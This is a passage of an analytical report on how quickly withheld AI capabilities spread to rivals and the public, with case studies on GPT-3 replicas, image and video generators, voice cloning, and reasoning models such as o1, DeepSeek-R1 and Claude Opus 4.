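The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was the cost of computing. GPT-2's imitators had needed about $50,000 for a training run. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million and the whole project $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. Meta's final run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7million, largely because it used a newer generation of NVIDIA chips that could be up to six times as efficient. But the whole OPT-175B project cost about $6 million, too much for the students and small groups who had copied GPT-2.

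Cottier estimates that computing for a typical project cost 16 times as much as labour (range 3 to 81) and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Cottier is 85% confident that in the first two years every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or a partnership that included one.

Expertise was the next obstacle. A model of this size does not fit on one processor, so engineers have to divide the work among hundreds and keep the training from failing partway through. Cottier thinks a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Skill and money could partly substitute for each other. A leading laboratory might have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million of computing, while four people with modest experience would have needed about $10 million to allow for mistakes.

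Running a finished copy was far cheaper than training one. Cottier estimated that someone with BLOOM's weights could have produced text equal to 1% of Twitter's daily volume, every day for a year, for about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labour. Buying the same amount of text from OpenAI would have cost about $1.9 million, if OpenAI had allowed it. Withholding the weights was therefore a real barrier to propagandists, but it largely disappeared once someone else had paid to train a copy and published it.

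DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but Cottier concludes that they lacked the conviction that much larger language models would be so useful. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI but might not have made such a model a priority. A forecast based on the price of training would have been fairly useful for predicting when the public could download a copy, but of little use for predicting when DeepMind would have one.

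### Sponsors, shared tools and EleutherAI

Sponsored computing and open-source software for training very large models both sped up copying by making it cheaper or easier. French research agencies, for example, gave BigScience about €3 million for BLOOM. The most important software was Megatron-LM, which grew out of code NVIDIA released in 2019. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used it.

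Developers who never publish a large model's weights, or who have no large model, still publish datasets, tools and smaller models that together make large models easier to reproduce. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. For example, EleutherAI's public text collection, the Pile, supplied part of the training data for OPT-175B. Every developer in the nine case studies also published its model's architecture and training settings. Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings saves about 8% (range 1% to 20%) of the cost of reproducing a model. The lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by perhaps two months and OPT-175B by two weeks. Each of these savings is small compared with a lag of two years, but they are cumulative.

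EleutherAI, a volunteer collective whose original goal was to replicate GPT-3, depended heavily on one sponsor. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, was a co-founder. Google's free cloud programme did not provide enough computing power. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then lent the group GPUs free of charge, to test its own hardware and learn what customers would need to train large models. CoreWeave's limited budget and a worldwide chip shortage kept the resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, to 20 billion parameters.

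Members of EleutherAI disputed that the group lacked the ability to replicate GPT-3. Sid Black, the largest contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that they could probably have done it with more GPUs, and later put the chance at around 40 to 50%. Cottier thought this overconfident, because a team that has never trained a model of that size has not yet faced the problems that arise at that scale. But if Black was even roughly right, a sponsor providing more GPUs could have ended the open-weight lag in early 2022. EleutherAI published its weights for anyone to download, so a full-size copy would probably have spread more widely than Meta's did.

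### How an announcement shortens its own lag

Cottier ranks publicity as the strongest accelerating factor. Before GPT-3, a company had to risk millions of dollars on a model that might be only slightly better than its predecessors. OpenAI's announcement removed much of that risk, even though the weights were withheld, because it showed that the approach worked and gave the model's approximate size, method and results.

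OpenAI tried to limit attention to GPT-3. It wrote the paper in a deliberately dull style, discussed the model's weaknesses and skipped the usual blog post. This worked for about six weeks, during which Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak. Then people with early access to the API, which OpenAI had chosen as the safer form of release, began posting demonstrations on Twitter. The most striking showed GPT-3 writing working software. These demonstrations brought GPT-3 far more publicity than the paper had. Searches rose sharply after 11 July and peaked between 19 and 25 July.

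Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. If that is right for DeepMind, Gopher would have arrived about 13 months after GPT-3 without that knowledge, which cut the **rival lag** almost in half. Irving supports a modest version of this claim. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved other developers forward by about a year. Turc, however, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. GPT-3 probably did speed up other developers, but estimates of how much are close to guesswork.

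Withholding the weights also gave others a reason to train their own models, as it had with GPT-2. *OPT* said that models available only through APIs were hard to study, and BigScience gave a similar reason for BLOOM. Meta and BigScience both spent millions of dollars partly to provide the access OpenAI had refused.

A developer that warns defenders so that society can prepare therefore also informs its competitors. Keeping quiet about GPT-3 for longer would have slowed DeepMind more than withholding the weights did, but it would also have left everyone else less time to prepare.

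### Cottier's forecasts and how they have fared

Cottier published the study in December 2022 and attached probabilities to several predictions, so it is one of the few early works on diffusion whose forecasts readers can score for accuracy.

| Forecast | Cottier's confidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The three leading language-model developers will publish less openly, on average, in each later year than in 2022 | 70% | Correct so far |
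| Google will openly publish fewer of its best-performing language models | 65% | Correct |
| For five years, at least one developer will stay within a year of the best models and spread its capabilities on purpose | 70% | Holding, but runs to late 2027 |
| Groups without access will remain frustrated enough to persuade such a developer to help them | 80% | Unresolved and hard to measure |
| After five years, this source of open models will have shrunk substantially, because leaders are too far ahead or followers judge publication too risky | Over 50% | Too early to judge |
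| Publishing training code long after the original model will speed up the leaders' later releases by no more than a month | 90% | Untestable, since nobody can observe the alternative |

The evidence for the first forecast is strong. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and computation out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, though it had disclosed all three for GPT-3. A year later OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it still offered its flagship models only through APIs and products. It said this had allowed it to work with Microsoft to detect and stop state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. OpenAI has since published the weights of some models, but not of its best ones.

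Google likewise sells access to its flagship Gemini models and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Cottier's forecast about Google was the easier of the two, because Google had already withheld its strongest language models, LaMDA and PaLM, at the time of the forecast.

Two correct forecasts, made with 65% and 70% confidence, are mildly encouraging. They count for less than two independent successes because they are related, as Google was one of the three leading developers. The third forecast matters more for release windows. Cottier named Meta as a developer that might keep publishing strong models, and by 2026 Chinese companies such as Moonshot had largely taken over that role.

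Cottier also expected, without giving a probability, that about 20 more developers would train GPT-3-like models by August 2024. Companies often keep the size of their training runs secret, so this can't be checked against a complete count. Cottier thought the best future models would be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3, and that developers without access would be more than two years behind the leaders. Training a leading model did become much more expensive, but by 2026 open-weight developers were only months behind.

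## Image and video generators, 2022 to 2024

DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI announced on 6 April 2022, had a downloadable counterpart in under five months, compared with about two years for GPT-3. DALL-E 2 produced pictures from typed descriptions, and the results could often pass as photographs. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a two-step process. One network turned the description into a numerical summary of a suitable picture. A second network, a diffusion model, then started from random noise and removed it bit by bit until a picture matching the summary was left.

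OpenAI staged the release of DALL-E 2 by user group. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), about 400 people had access at first, including OpenAI employees and board members, and none could use the model commercially. Filters blocked requests that OpenAI considered inappropriate, sometimes clumsily. In a demonstration described in The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022), they blocked "a pig with the head of a sheep". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's head of research, told the newspaper that DALL-E was "not a product" and that the preview was meant to help the company understand the model and build in protections.

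Google was stricter and released neither of the two image generators it described in 2022, Imagen (May) and Parti (June). *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) gave harassment, misinformation and social bias as reasons for withholding Imagen. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) raised similar concerns about Parti. It suggested putting an invisible watermark in every generated picture, but noted that this would not prevent harm to people whose likenesses were used without consent.

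### No forecast in months

None of the three papers' discussions of risks estimates when other developers would have an equivalent model. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), warns that generated images were becoming harder to tell from authentic ones. Parti's developers mentioned the "fast pace of development" in the field but did not say how long their restraint would matter.

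Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were keen to get DALL-E 2 out because "they were seeing that others were catching up". This implied that rivals would soon have similar models, and that forecast was correct. But it was a reason to show the model sooner, as expected progress at Google had been for GPT-2. OpenAI's risk document acknowledged that the preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology.

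The New York Times reporter wrote that others "may soon" give almost anyone the same powers, a forecast about public access that again had no number. There was already some evidence for it, since Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, had built and released a simpler imitation from a paper on the first DALL-E.

### One and a half to four and a half months

| Lag | Event that ended it | Date in 2022 | Months from announcement |
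|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lag | Google describes Imagen | 23 May | 1.5 |
| Access lag, loose standard | Midjourney opens its test to the public | 12 July | 3 |
| Access lag, stricter standard | The public can use Stable Diffusion through a website | Late August | 4.5 |
| Open-weight lag | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights | 22 August | 4.5 |

The rival lag was at most a month and a half, since Google must have finished Imagen before describing it. This lag also has the best evidence that the rival model was equivalent to DALL-E 2. Google's researchers assembled 200 difficult prompts, some taken from other researchers' work and from Reddit. They showed people sets of eight pictures from each of two models and asked which set was better. People preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both image quality and match to the description. Google chose the prompts, so the test may have favoured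 its own model, but it did compare the models directly.

The same researchers also showed participants an Imagen picture beside a real photograph and asked which looked more real. Participants chose Imagen's picture about 39% of the time, or about 44% when the test left out pictures of people (50% would mean they could not tell the difference). Imagen was therefore less convincing at drawing people, the skill a maker of fake news photographs needs most.

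The models rank in a similar order on automatic scores. The most common score, FID, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On a standard set of captions, DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, Imagen 7.27 and Parti 7.23. Parti's developers warned against relying on FID alone. On another test, an older model trained on the test's own images scored 14.12, slightly better than the 15.97 for Parti without such training, although Parti's pictures looked much more realistic.

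Evidence about the two public rivals is weaker. Midjourney, a small company that offered its generator through the chat service Discord, was known more for painterly images than for convincing photographs, so it ended the access lag only for misuse that does not need much realism. Early reviewers mostly judged Stable Diffusion by eye. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called it similar to DALL-E. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) also found the two similar in function, but noted that Stable Diffusion's results were not yet perfectly convincing.

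Stable Diffusion was arguably more dangerous than DALL-E 2, because its users could make pictures that DALL-E 2's filters blocked, including fake images of public figures. It was probably slightly worse at generating images but much better suited to abuse, so it is fair to treat its release as the end of the open-weight lag. The lag would be longer if measured by the ability to make flawless fake photographs.

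The starting date is also debatable. OpenAI described an earlier image generator in *GLIDE* in December 2021. It released a much smaller model, with 300 million parameters, trained on images from which it had removed people. When OpenAI later compared DALL-E 2 with the full GLIDE model, people found DALL-E 2's pictures more realistic 49% of the time. DALL-E 2's main advantage was variety, where it won about 70% of comparisons. So if the worry is realistic fakes, OpenAI had the capability by December 2021, and the open-weight lag was about eight months.

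Imagen took longer to match. In April 2023 DeepFloyd, a research group at Stability AI, published the weights of a model based on Imagen's design and reported an FID of 6.66. By that imperfect measure, open-weight models lagged Imagen by 11 months.

### Stability AI's failed staging

Stability AI had planned its own staged release. First, more than 10,000 testers used Stable Diffusion through Discord. Then, on 10 August, the company announced that it was giving the weights themselves to about 1,000 researchers. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised a public release "soon".

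Someone leaked Stable Diffusion's weights before the official release. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release. Users of the forum 4chan used the leaked model to make fake pornographic images of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, five days before the official release. Stability AI included a classifier to block offensive images in its official package, but ActuIA reported that users could turn it off.

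The leak shortened the open-weight lag by only a few days, because Stability AI was about to publish anyway. It would have mattered far more if the company had meant to keep the weights among researchers for a year. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who have a copy. If each of n recipients independently leaks the file with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is

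1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1,000 people receive a model's weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. If each has a one-in-200 chance, it is over 99%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why vetting individuals carefully is not enough when the group is large. Meta's Llama leaked in much the same way in March 2023. Forecasters should probably assume that weights held by a thousand outsiders will soon be public.

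### Why image models spread faster than GPT-3

Cost was the largest difference. Training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100 processors, according to its documentation, which Mostaque valued at about $600,000 at market prices. That is a twentieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run, though it leaves out experiments and salaries. Image models were also much smaller. Even Imagen had only about 3 billion parameters across its three image networks, plus 4.6 billion in a text network that Google had trained earlier, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

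Stable Diffusion saved further computing by working on compressed images. A 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion compressed this to a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. It ran all the repeated noise-removal steps on that grid, then expanded the result to full size. This also let anyone with a good graphics card run the model at home, which they could not do with a model of GPT-3's size.

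The training data were public too. LAION, a non-profit, had published huge lists of web images with their captions. Stable Diffusion's developers trained their model on them, and Google trained Imagen on about 400 million of LAION's image-caption pairs and 460 million of its own. An audit of an early LAION collection had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues cited that audit as a reason not to release Imagen, while Stability AI relied on its optional filter.

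OpenAI could have done little to control the methods behind Stable Diffusion, because it was not really a copy of DALL-E 2. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, building on a design their group had published in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. However, the part of Stable Diffusion that interpreted the user's text came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had published in 2021. Competing laboratories also helped one another directly. Parti's developers thanked the DALL-E 2 team for advice on evaluation and the Imagen team for sharing nearly complete results before publication.

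Someone also had to pay to train a model and then give it away. Google had the computing and the better model but kept it closed. Stability AI made openness its selling point and supplied the computing, as CoreWeave had done for EleutherAI on a smaller scale. The computing cost $600,000, which hundreds of companies could have afforded, so a forecaster in April 2022 only had to predict that one of them would choose to do the same, a safer prediction than it had been for GPT-3.

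### OpenAI drops its waiting list

OpenAI steadily widened access to DALL-E 2. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, and on 20 July it started inviting a million more and selling image credits. It dropped the waiting list on 28 September, almost six months after announcing the model and five weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion's weights. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

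OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives safety reasons for the timing. It says the company had learned from real use, made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and built new ways to detect and stop misuse. It does not mention competitors. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney probably influenced the decision, given the timing and especially what Brundage had said in April, but the evidence is circumstantial.

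Most of these improvements protected only OpenAI's own service. A better filter on DALL-E 2 does not restrict someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home. The months before August would have been more useful to the public if websites had used them to prepare for fake images from any source, for example by giving victims a way to have them removed. OpenAI said it would use the preview to study and improve its own model, which is a reasonable purpose for a staged release but a different one from giving society time to prepare.

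### Sora: ten months for video

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, which could turn a written description into a video up to a minute long. OpenAI gave access to specialists in misinformation, hateful content and bias, who would test it for risks, and to some artists and film-makers. It also promised to build tools for detecting misleading video and to consult policymakers and educators. The announcement gave no release date or estimate of when others would catch up. In March, Murati told The Wall Street Journal that Sora would be available that year, possibly within a few months.

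OpenAI released its video generator Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, about ten months after previewing it. Caution was only part of the reason for the delay. In a public question session on Reddit in October, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said the company still had to perfect the model and find enough computing power, as well as deal with safety and impersonation. The version it released was a new, faster one. OpenAI might have needed most of those ten months even without worries about misuse.

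Competitors needed less time. Google announced its video model Veo on 14 May, so the rival lag was about three months if the samples Google chose were representative. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, opened Kling in June to people with a Chinese phone number. Luma AI opened Dream Machine to the public on 12 June, Runway opened Gen-3 Alpha to paying customers on 1 July, and Kling became available worldwide on 24 July. The access lag was four to five months, and the public had several alternatives during the second half of OpenAI's wait.

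It is hard to tell whether those services matched Sora, because outsiders had only the clips that OpenAI had chosen to show. Dream Machine's clips lasted about five seconds, and the Sora that customers received in December was limited to 20 seconds, so both fell far short of a coherent minute of video. Realism matters more than length for a short fake news clip, and the best services were probably close to Sora in realism.

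The open-weight lag was nine and a half to twelve months. Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo on 3 December 2024, six days before Sora's release. Tencent had 60 evaluators compare it with five closed models, including Runway's and Luma's but not Sora, on 1,533 prompts, and HunyuanVideo came first overall. In February 2025 Alibaba published Wan 2.1 and reported a score of 86.2% on VBench, against 84.3% for Sora. VBench is an automated test of qualities such as smooth motion and whether objects keep their shape. The two-point lead is decent evidence that the models were similar in quality, but it does not establish that their videos would fool equally many people.

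Sora also had a leak on 26 November 2024, when a group of artists with early access put a tool online that let anyone generate videos with the model. The artists objected to what they saw as unpaid testing and publicity work. OpenAI suspended their access after about three hours, which ended the leak because the model was still on OpenAI's servers.

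## Voice cloning, 2023 onward

Voice-cloning software uses a short recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like that person reading a given text. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each described such a system between January 2023 and March 2024 without releasing it to the public. None of them said how long others would need to catch up. When Meta and OpenAI made their announcements, the start-up ElevenLabs was already offering voice cloning to anyone with a web browser.

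### How the systems work

Developers of earlier systems usually had to retrain them for each new speaker or accept a poor likeness. Microsoft's VALL-E avoids this by treating speech much as GPT-2 treated text. A compression program reduces each second of sound from the normal 24,000 measurements to 600 codes, arranged in 75 steps of eight. The first code in each step carries the most information, and the other seven add detail. One network predicts the first codes in sequence, and a second fills in the rest. To clone a voice, the user supplies three seconds of speech, its transcript and a new text, and VALL-E continues the recording in the same voice. It tends to keep the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room.

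Meta trained Voicebox by hiding part of a recording and having the model reconstruct it from the surrounding sound and the full transcript. To clone a voice, Voicebox treats the speech for the new text as a gap after a sample of the voice, which can be as short as two seconds. OpenAI's Voice Engine needs a 15-second sample and generates speech by removing noise step by step, as Stable Diffusion does with images.

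These models were cheap to train by the standards of GPT-3. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports training VALL-E with 16 NVIDIA processors and 60,000 hours of audiobook recordings from a public collection. The main network in Voicebox has 330 million parameters, slightly fewer than the second-smallest GPT-2. A forecaster who looked at the cost of copying these models would have expected a short lag.

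### What each company held back

Microsoft researchers published the VALL-E paper on 5 January 2023 with sound samples but no model. They warned of "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker" and suggested building a detector, but did not expressly give the risk as their reason for withholding the model. The closest they came to a forecast was a prediction about the method. They believed that more data and a larger model could almost solve the problem of cloning unfamiliar voices, and in saying so they also told competitors what to try.

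Microsoft has continued this policy. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an improved version scored at least as well as real recordings on two standard test sets. The paper called it "purely a research project" and said there were no plans for a product or public access. That statement was still on Microsoft's website in July 2026.

Meta said in *Introducing Voicebox* (16 June 2023) that it was not releasing the model or code "at this time" because of the potential for misuse. The announcement did not specify a harm, as The Independent pointed out, or a condition for a later release. Meta has not published the model since.

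Meta offered a detector as its main protection. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) reports that it separated real recordings from the model's output perfectly. It probably did this by recognising traces of the vocoder, the component that turns the model's output into sound. When the researchers passed the real recordings through the same vocoder, accuracy fell to 91% for clips that were mostly synthetic and 70% for clips that were about a third synthetic. They tested the detector only on speech from Voicebox, which no outsider could use, so its ability to detect the cloned voices already in circulation was unproven.

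OpenAI waited longest to announce. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it built Voice Engine in late 2022 and began demonstrating it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. The model then supplied voices for ChatGPT from September and for a paid speech service from November. The public was already using the model before the announcement, but only with preset voices that OpenAI had made with professional actors. OpenAI withheld the ability to give the model a new voice sample.

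On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced that a small group of partners was testing its voice-cloning technology. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, and OpenAI watermarked the audio. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said people needed to understand where the technology was going "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". This wording implied that others would spread the technology, but OpenAI didn't predict when.

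OpenAI still restricts voice cloning. In December 2025 it announced broader access to what it now calls Custom Voices, though *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) described the feature as limited to eligible customers. By October 2026 a customer also had to upload a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase. That month, *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Six Colors, 2026) reported that the company was retiring its older speech models, the line Voice Engine had powered.

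### Lags of eighteen days, zero and less than zero

ElevenLabs opened its test service on 23 January 2023. According to Gizmodo, its Voice Lab feature let users clone a voice from a small audio sample. Within a week, 4chan members were posting clips of celebrities' cloned voices speaking racist and homophobic abuse. The company admitted to a "crazy weekend", as AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported, and announced new safeguards on 1 February.

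| Withheld model | Announced | Sample needed | ElevenLabs opened | Access lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | 5 January 2023 | 3 seconds | 18 days later | 18 days |
| Voicebox | 16 June 2023 | 2 seconds | 5 months earlier | Zero |
| Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | 15 seconds | 14 months earlier | Zero |

If ElevenLabs counts as equivalent, the **access lag** for Voice Engine was zero by the usual count from the announcement. Minus 14 months is more informative, because it shows how long the public had already had a similar tool. OpenAI's delay in announcing Voice Engine accounts for most of that time. If OpenAI had announced it when it was built, the lag would have been positive, at one or two months.

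The **rival lag** for VALL-E was probably zero as well, since OpenAI had built Voice Engine by the end of 2022. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that in January 2023. Funding was not a major barrier. ElevenLabs had announced only $2 million in early funding when its service opened, according to the news site ForkLog.

ElevenLabs needed more audio, and ForkLog reported that users had to upload more than a minute of speech. This requirement hardly matters when the target is a politician or anyone else who posts videos online. It matters more when the target is a private person whose voice a fraudster hears only briefly on the telephone, and the access lag was longer for cloning from such short samples. In 2024, The Decoder noted that commercial services still needed longer samples than VALL-E 2.

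### Error rates and listening tests

The best comparisons involve YourTTS, a cloning model whose weights were already public when Microsoft announced VALL-E. Researchers gave each system three-second samples of people it had not been trained on and had it read sentences in their voices. One program transcribed the resulting speech, and another scored how closely each cloned voice matched the speaker's. Both research teams also asked people to rate the likeness out of five.

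| | Words wrong | Similarity score | Listeners' rating, Microsoft's test | Listeners' rating, Meta's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.2% | 0.754 | 4.50 | 4.01 |
| YourTTS (public) | 7.7% | 0.337 | 3.45 | 3.19 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 | 4.38 | – |
| Voicebox | 1.9% | 0.681 | – | 3.71 |

The ratings are comparable only within a column, because listeners judge each voice partly against the others they hear. Meta's researchers left VALL-E out of their listening test because they had no copy of it. The speech recognition program made fewer errors on Voicebox's speech than on real recordings, but this shows only that Voicebox's speech was easy for the program to transcribe.

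VALL-E was clearly better than YourTTS, the public model, at sounding like a particular person, but listeners rated it only 0.12 points more natural on a scale from −3 to 3. On a second set of speakers with more varied accents, its lead in likeness shrank from 0.93 points to 0.11, although YourTTS had an unfair advantage there because its training data included most of those speakers. People limited to downloadable software in January 2023 would usually have got a noticeably worse clone, so the **open-weight lag** was longer than zero.

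F5-TTS, whose developers published its weights in October 2024, probably ended the open-weight lag for both Voicebox and VALL-E. On a slightly different selection of the same recordings, they reported that it got 2.4% of words wrong and scored 0.66 for similarity. Voicebox scored 0.662 on the same version of the similarity measure, which compares the clone with the original sample instead of a re-encoded copy. That makes the lag about 16 months for Voicebox and at most 21 for VALL-E. These figures are rough because they rest on automatic scores and an earlier open model may have been good enough.

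Voice Engine has no comparable date because OpenAI published samples but no error rates. Coqui, a small speech company, had released XTTS in autumn 2023, a downloadable model that could clone a voice from about six seconds of audio. It is unclear whether XTTS sounded as good as Voice Engine. The case for treating ElevenLabs as equivalent also rests on people's impressions. Vice, whose reporters found the first 4chan clips, wrote that they were high quality and seemed to have been easy to make.

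### Voice authentication as an implied forecast

Some banks let customers identify themselves by phone with their voice, which software compares with a stored voiceprint. In March 2024 OpenAI put "phasing out voice based authentication" first on its list of steps for society to take. If OpenAI withheld Voice Engine to give banks time to do this, it was assuming that criminals would not have good enough voice clones before the banks had finished.

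OpenAI did not say how long it would take banks to replace voice authentication. A bank has to choose another method, change its telephone systems and move its customers over, which could easily take a year. If it started on the day of OpenAI's post and needed a year, it would have finished 26 months after ElevenLabs opened.

The attack had already worked before OpenAI gave its advice. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs to pass the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. In May 2023 Recorded Future (2023), a security company, warned that criminals were already misusing voice cloning and that it could defeat voice-based authentication. OpenAI's advice was therefore at least 13 months late as a forecast, but it was sound as a warning, whether or not Voice Engine existed.

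In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move large sums. A 16-month delay in release would not have been enough time for those institutions to stop, even if no other cloning service had existed.

### Robocalls and fraud

Regulators moved faster after a public scandal. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls that used a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs banned the account behind the audio (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). In February, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls were illegal under existing law. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, but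 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in 2025.

The ruling came seven weeks before OpenAI's preview. OpenAI's private briefings may have helped prepare officials, but the ruling's visible cause was the misuse of a service that anyone could already buy.

Reliable figures on voice-cloning fraud are hard to find. The US Federal Trade Commission counted about $2.7 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2023, but that total covers every kind of impersonation, including by email and text message. Victims often cannot tell whether a caller's voice was synthetic, and a fraudster can also succeed without cloning a voice, by telling a plausible story over a bad telephone line. The total therefore can't show whether withholding any of the three models prevented fraud.

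### The case for withholding anyway

A company can reasonably withhold a model even when the public has something similar, if its own version would make abuse easier. The shorter samples would do that, and so would greater speed. At its fastest setting, Voicebox produced ten seconds of speech in about 0.3 seconds, compared with about six seconds for VALL-E. A fraudster needs that speed to hold a live conversation in someone else's voice, but not to leave a recorded message.

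Price matters for robocalls and other bulk uses, so a cheaper model can do more harm even if it sounds no better. OpenAI also had a far larger audience than ElevenLabs. A cloning tool in ChatGPT would have reached many people who would never have looked for a specialist service, including those tempted to imitate a classmate or a former partner.

These are good reasons to add safeguards, and OpenAI proposed two: checking that the speaker had agreed, and blocking voices too similar to those of prominent people. The same reasons are weaker grounds for a long delay, because every month of restriction postponed uses like the partners' for people outside the preview. Those uses included restoring a young brain tumour patient's voice from a school project video.

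By 2026 other large companies were releasing voice cloning with safeguards rather than withholding it. Constantin's *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (2026) reports that Google sells a service that clones a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check. Anyone who cannot pass such a check can use downloadable software. Botmonster Tech's *Voicebox clones your voice and gives it to Claude Code* (2026) describes a free program that clones voices on the user's own computer, using any of seven speech models. The program is unrelated to Meta's withheld model of the same name.

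## Reasoning and biology, 2024 to 2026: from o1 and Claude Opus 4 to open-weight models

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and let paying ChatGPT users try it immediately. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which made it much better than earlier models at mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text. Hiding the raw text also made distillation harder, because rivals could not train their own models to imitate it.

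In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with a different restriction, blocking requests for help with biological weapons. Neither company withheld its model, so the diffusion lag determined how long the restrictions would make a difference.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the length of OpenAI's lead

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024 and published the weights of the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1 in September 2024, and the version it released that December scored 79.2%. R1 did slightly worse than o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

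The **open-weight lag** was therefore a little over four months. The **access lag** was just over two months, if DeepSeek's preview counts as equivalent, and the **rival lag** was no longer than that. R1 also displayed its full reasoning, and its licence allowed others to train on it, so from then on imitators had plenty of worked examples and didn't need OpenAI's.

OpenAI did not predict how long its lead would last, and most of the estimates other people gave before R1 were too long. In late 2024 Ben Cottier, who led a study at the research group Epoch AI, told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. One of the study's examples was Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. The estimate was based on past gaps, but applying it to o1 would have meant expecting an open-weight equivalent in September 2025, eight months after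 R1 came out.

In December 2024, five weeks before R1 appeared, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told ABC News that he used to think America was a couple of years ahead of China, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. By his earlier estimate, a Chinese equivalent of o1 would have arrived in autumn 2026.

Eleven days after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would keep producing better models but hold less of a lead than in previous years. The comparison with open models partly supports this. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around R1's release and then grew, until open models performed on private tests like closed models from 8 to 10 months earlier. That lag is still shorter than the 16 months for GPT-4, but a forecaster who expected R1's four-month lag to persist would have underestimated later lags.

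R1 may have been a special case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that because the training method behind reasoning models was so new, developers had spent little on it, and several companies could briefly reach similar results. On that view, the lag is shortest just after someone discovers a cheap new method and grows as the leaders spend more on it.

### Claude Opus 4 and a forecast without a date

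Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. After testing the model, the company could not rule out that it would "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain biological weapons. For the first time, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject. ASL-3 also includes measures against theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

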